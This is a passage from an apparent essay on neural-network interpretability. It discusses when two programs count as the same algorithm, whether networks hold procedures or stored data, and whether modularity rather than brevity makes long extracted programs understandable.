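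Whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm also depends on what someone wants to know. Someone asking whether networks add numbers by adding angles can treat them as the same, but someone predicting which inputs will give weak scores needs to distinguish them, because only the Pizza has trouble with inputs on opposite sides of the circle.

Even for one person with one purpose, a series of tiny changes can connect two programs that look like very different algorithms. Suppose one program works down a tree of yes-or-no questions that is six levels deep. The tree contains 63 questions, but the program asks only six of them for any one input. A second program asks all 63 at once and looks up the answer in a table with 2^63 rows, one for each combination of replies. Blass and colleagues describe programs in between, which ask the first k questions at once, use a table to find how far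 down the tree the replies lead, and then ask the remaining questions one by one.

With k = 1 this is the tree, and with k = 63 it is the table. Increasing k by 1 hardly changes anything, so there is no obvious point where one algorithm becomes the other. A network's exact tree and a lookup table are therefore less distinct than they seem.

Some researchers have proposed precise criteria for what counts as an algorithm. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of the steps a program goes through. Under this definition, two differently written programs that return a true-or-false value unchanged can count as the same algorithm. But someone still has to decide how much detail a trace should contain, which depends on the purpose.

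Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs. A chain of rewriting rules converts one program into the other, and each rule must preserve the behaviour of every possible program. Each chain is scored by the length of the shortest description of its most complicated rule, and the distance is the lowest score any chain achieves. A tree and the table made from it should be close, because one short rule can convert any such tree. But any function can be computed by programs that are arbitrarily far apart. Doubrovinski also proves that if the function has infinitely many inputs, no general procedure can estimate these distances even roughly, so the measure clarifies the question but doesn't give researchers a practical test.

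### Algorithm or stored data?

So far we have assumed that a trained network contains a procedure to extract. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) object to the common claim that nobody knows how networks work. They argue that because people designed and built these systems, they know their structure, their purpose, and which function they are trained to approximate. Only the data compressed into the model, they say, remains unknown. They add that all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", can behave unpredictably, and that people use the vague word "understanding" to sell AI.

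We can know a network's structure, its purpose and the function it had to learn, so it is not a mystery in every respect. But these facts cover only the top and bottom of Marr's three levels and leave out the algorithm in the middle. In Van Rossem and Saxe's parity network, the structure, purpose and target function stayed the same while the network moved from memorised strings to a general procedure. Someone who knew only those three things couldn't have told which of the two it was using.

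Calling the contents compressed data leaves open whether they are an algorithm, because the same data can be compressed in many ways. A table of parities could be compressed into a slightly smaller table or into a two-state machine, and only the machine gives correct answers for strings that were not in the original table.

Many extracted programs contain both procedure and data. The program for Casper's transformer applies two additions and two comparisons to 452 stored numbers. The GPT-2 listing has fewer than 50 lines but needs 124 million parameters. Asking how much of a description is steps and how much is stored values is usually more informative than asking whether the network is procedure or data.

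Hill, in *Bigger than a Blackbox*, agrees with Guest and colleagues that networks are not black boxes but gives a different reason. Hill asks why anyone would expect a dog classifier to have parts that stand for a wet nose, ears or fur. People may recognise dogs by their gait or the tilt of their heads without being able to say so. Past societies explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, but nobody would now expect a network to have a neuron for phlegm. On this view, networks look mysterious only because we try to force them into familiar concepts.

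This is a good warning against assuming that the labels must exist, but it doesn't show that they are absent. Researchers have found a carry bit, planned box movements and circles of numbers in networks that nobody designed to use them. They have also failed to label most of the neurons in a network with 432 parameters. In some cases, such as modular multiplication, a familiar procedure appeared only after someone changed the coordinates. Researchers therefore have to check how well each network fits human concepts.

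Most networks may also lack short descriptions. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) compares tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Go seems to need so many rules that nobody knows the number, and a player who knew any small set of them would still improve a lot by learning the rest.

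Lillicrap and Kording expect broadly capable networks to be even harder to compress than networks that play Go. Most of what such a network contains comes from the world, which is full of facts that don't follow from any principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. As of 2019, researchers had trouble getting networks that classify a standard set of photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed versions weren't readable. The code that defines and trains such a network fills only a few pages, so Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how networks learn. Their formal conjecture is about brains, however, and they allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language that describes trained networks compactly.

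RASP and its descendants are attempts at such a language, and they have worked for small transformers. But the network whose translation shrank to three lines only had to find the most frequent letter, a task with a short rule. A program for a network that can output the capital of every country would have to include the list of capitals, or something equally long.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, are more hopeful. They accept that deep networks are difficult to understand but deny a fundamental trade-off between how well a model predicts and how well scientists can understand what it models. Large networks could still be understandable if understanding doesn't require a short description of the whole, and large programs written by people offer some evidence about whether it does.

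### Long programs that people wrote

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum worried about incomprehensible programs. Teams had built large systems over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the systems were in use. Nobody could fully explain how the systems reached their results, although institutions depended on them. So even a program written by people can be too large for anyone to understand.

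Reading the code may not help, for a reason that Peter Naur, another computer scientist, gave in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*. He argued that the most important product of programming is the programmers' theory of how the program works and why it has the form it has. One of his examples is a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a machine. A second team wanted to extend it and had the full code, the documentation and advice from the original team. Even so, the original programmers saw at once that several of the second team's proposals would ruin the compiler's design by adding patches where its existing structure already offered a simple solution.

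A trained network has no original team in this sense, because nobody has ever had a theory of its weights. Its developers have a theory only of the training code. Nobody has a theory of an extracted program either, until somebody works out why its parts are there. Naur would probably say that most of the work remains even after someone has printed 16 million correct lines.

In *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, Petricek (2020) suggests that large and small programs are different kinds of program, because people prove a few lines of code correct by one method and a realistic compiler by quite another. He draws on the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that a concept is nothing more than the operations people use to work with it, so a length measured with a ruler and one measured by the travel time of light are different kinds of length. Petricek thinks networks are an even harder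 case, because the number of paths that information can take grows exponentially with the number of layers, and because no one ever knew why a particular weight has its value.

On this view, we shouldn't demand that a million-line program be understandable in the way that Euclid's algorithm is. But most methods programmers use on large systems rely on somebody having had a reason for each part.

Mathematicians had a similar argument about long proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on more than a thousand hours of computer calculation that no person could check by hand. Three years later, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read all of it and be convinced. He concluded that accepting the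 four-colour theorem means accepting a kind of experimental evidence into mathematics.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four color theorem's proof that a proof checker could verify, so mathematicians now only need to trust a fairly small program. That made the theorem more certain, but the case-by-case calculation was no more enlightening. Similarly, a computer could verify that a huge tree extracted from a network matches it on every input, and a reader would still learn very little by looking through the branches.

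### Local lookup and modularity

Short descriptions can be unreadable too. The blog post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* discusses an objection to equating understanding with compression. A ZIP file of a network's weights is shorter than the weights, but making one does not amount to understanding the network.

One explanation in the discussion is that ZIP saves space merely because trained weights mostly follow a bell curve, and computers store such numbers inefficiently. ZIP also does not take into account what the numbers are for. A matrix with the entries 0.588, −0.809, 0.809 and 0.588 is a rotation by 54°, which is a much shorter and more useful description than any compressed list of the four decimals.

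The post suggests adding a second requirement, local decodability, which means that a reader can answer a question about one part of the network by looking at a small part of the description. A standard ZIP file fails this requirement because a reader usually has to unpack much of it to recover one detail. Local decodability matches how people use what they know, since they don't review everything they know about a subject to answer one question about it. However, it can make the description much longer. In coding theory, if a reader may look at only two places to recover each bit, the length of the code must grow exponentially with the length of the message.

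Local lookup can't replace brevity as a test by itself, because a lookup table passes it perfectly. A reader can find out what Block's machine will say next by reading only one of its stored conversations. A decision tree does nearly as well, since each input follows a single path.

One reply to the post asks why the parts of an explanation should match parts of the original file, and proposes modularity instead. A modular description has parts with clear interfaces, so a reader can reason with a part without looking inside it. For example, anyone who knows what sorting does can use the line "Sort the list" without knowing the sorting method. Such parts resemble the large steps that Filan's proposal allows.

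Modularity separates the three descriptions much better than length does. The addition program has a carry, which a reader can understand once and then use for every column. No part of the table is used for more than one input. The tree repeats the same tests, as the tree for the six-weight network repeats "y > 0". In a full tree for 512 neurons, the last neuron's test could appear 2^511 times. Changing that neuron's threshold would take one edit in the network but an edit to every copy of the test in the tree, so the exact tree is less modular than the network it came from. The 16-million-line translation has the same fault, because it spreads the last layer's four attention heads over 16 million instructions.

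A long program could therefore be readable if a few well-understood parts accounted for most of its computation. The Sokoban planner is the best example so far in a network of that size, since it applies the same kernels at every square. Other networks may be harder to separate into parts. Keane's ablations suggest that the parts of the 432-parameter network depend heavily on one another. The bag of heuristics for arithmetic is somewhere in between, because each neuron has a fairly simple label but the answer depends on the combined outputs of many neurons.

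Modularity is easy to fake, since anyone can split a network in half or give a part a label that fits only the examples they looked at. A module helps a reader only if its label is much shorter than its contents and still lets the reader predict what the module does on new inputs. A million-line program could meet that standard even if nobody read most of it, just as programmers use an operating system without reading its code.
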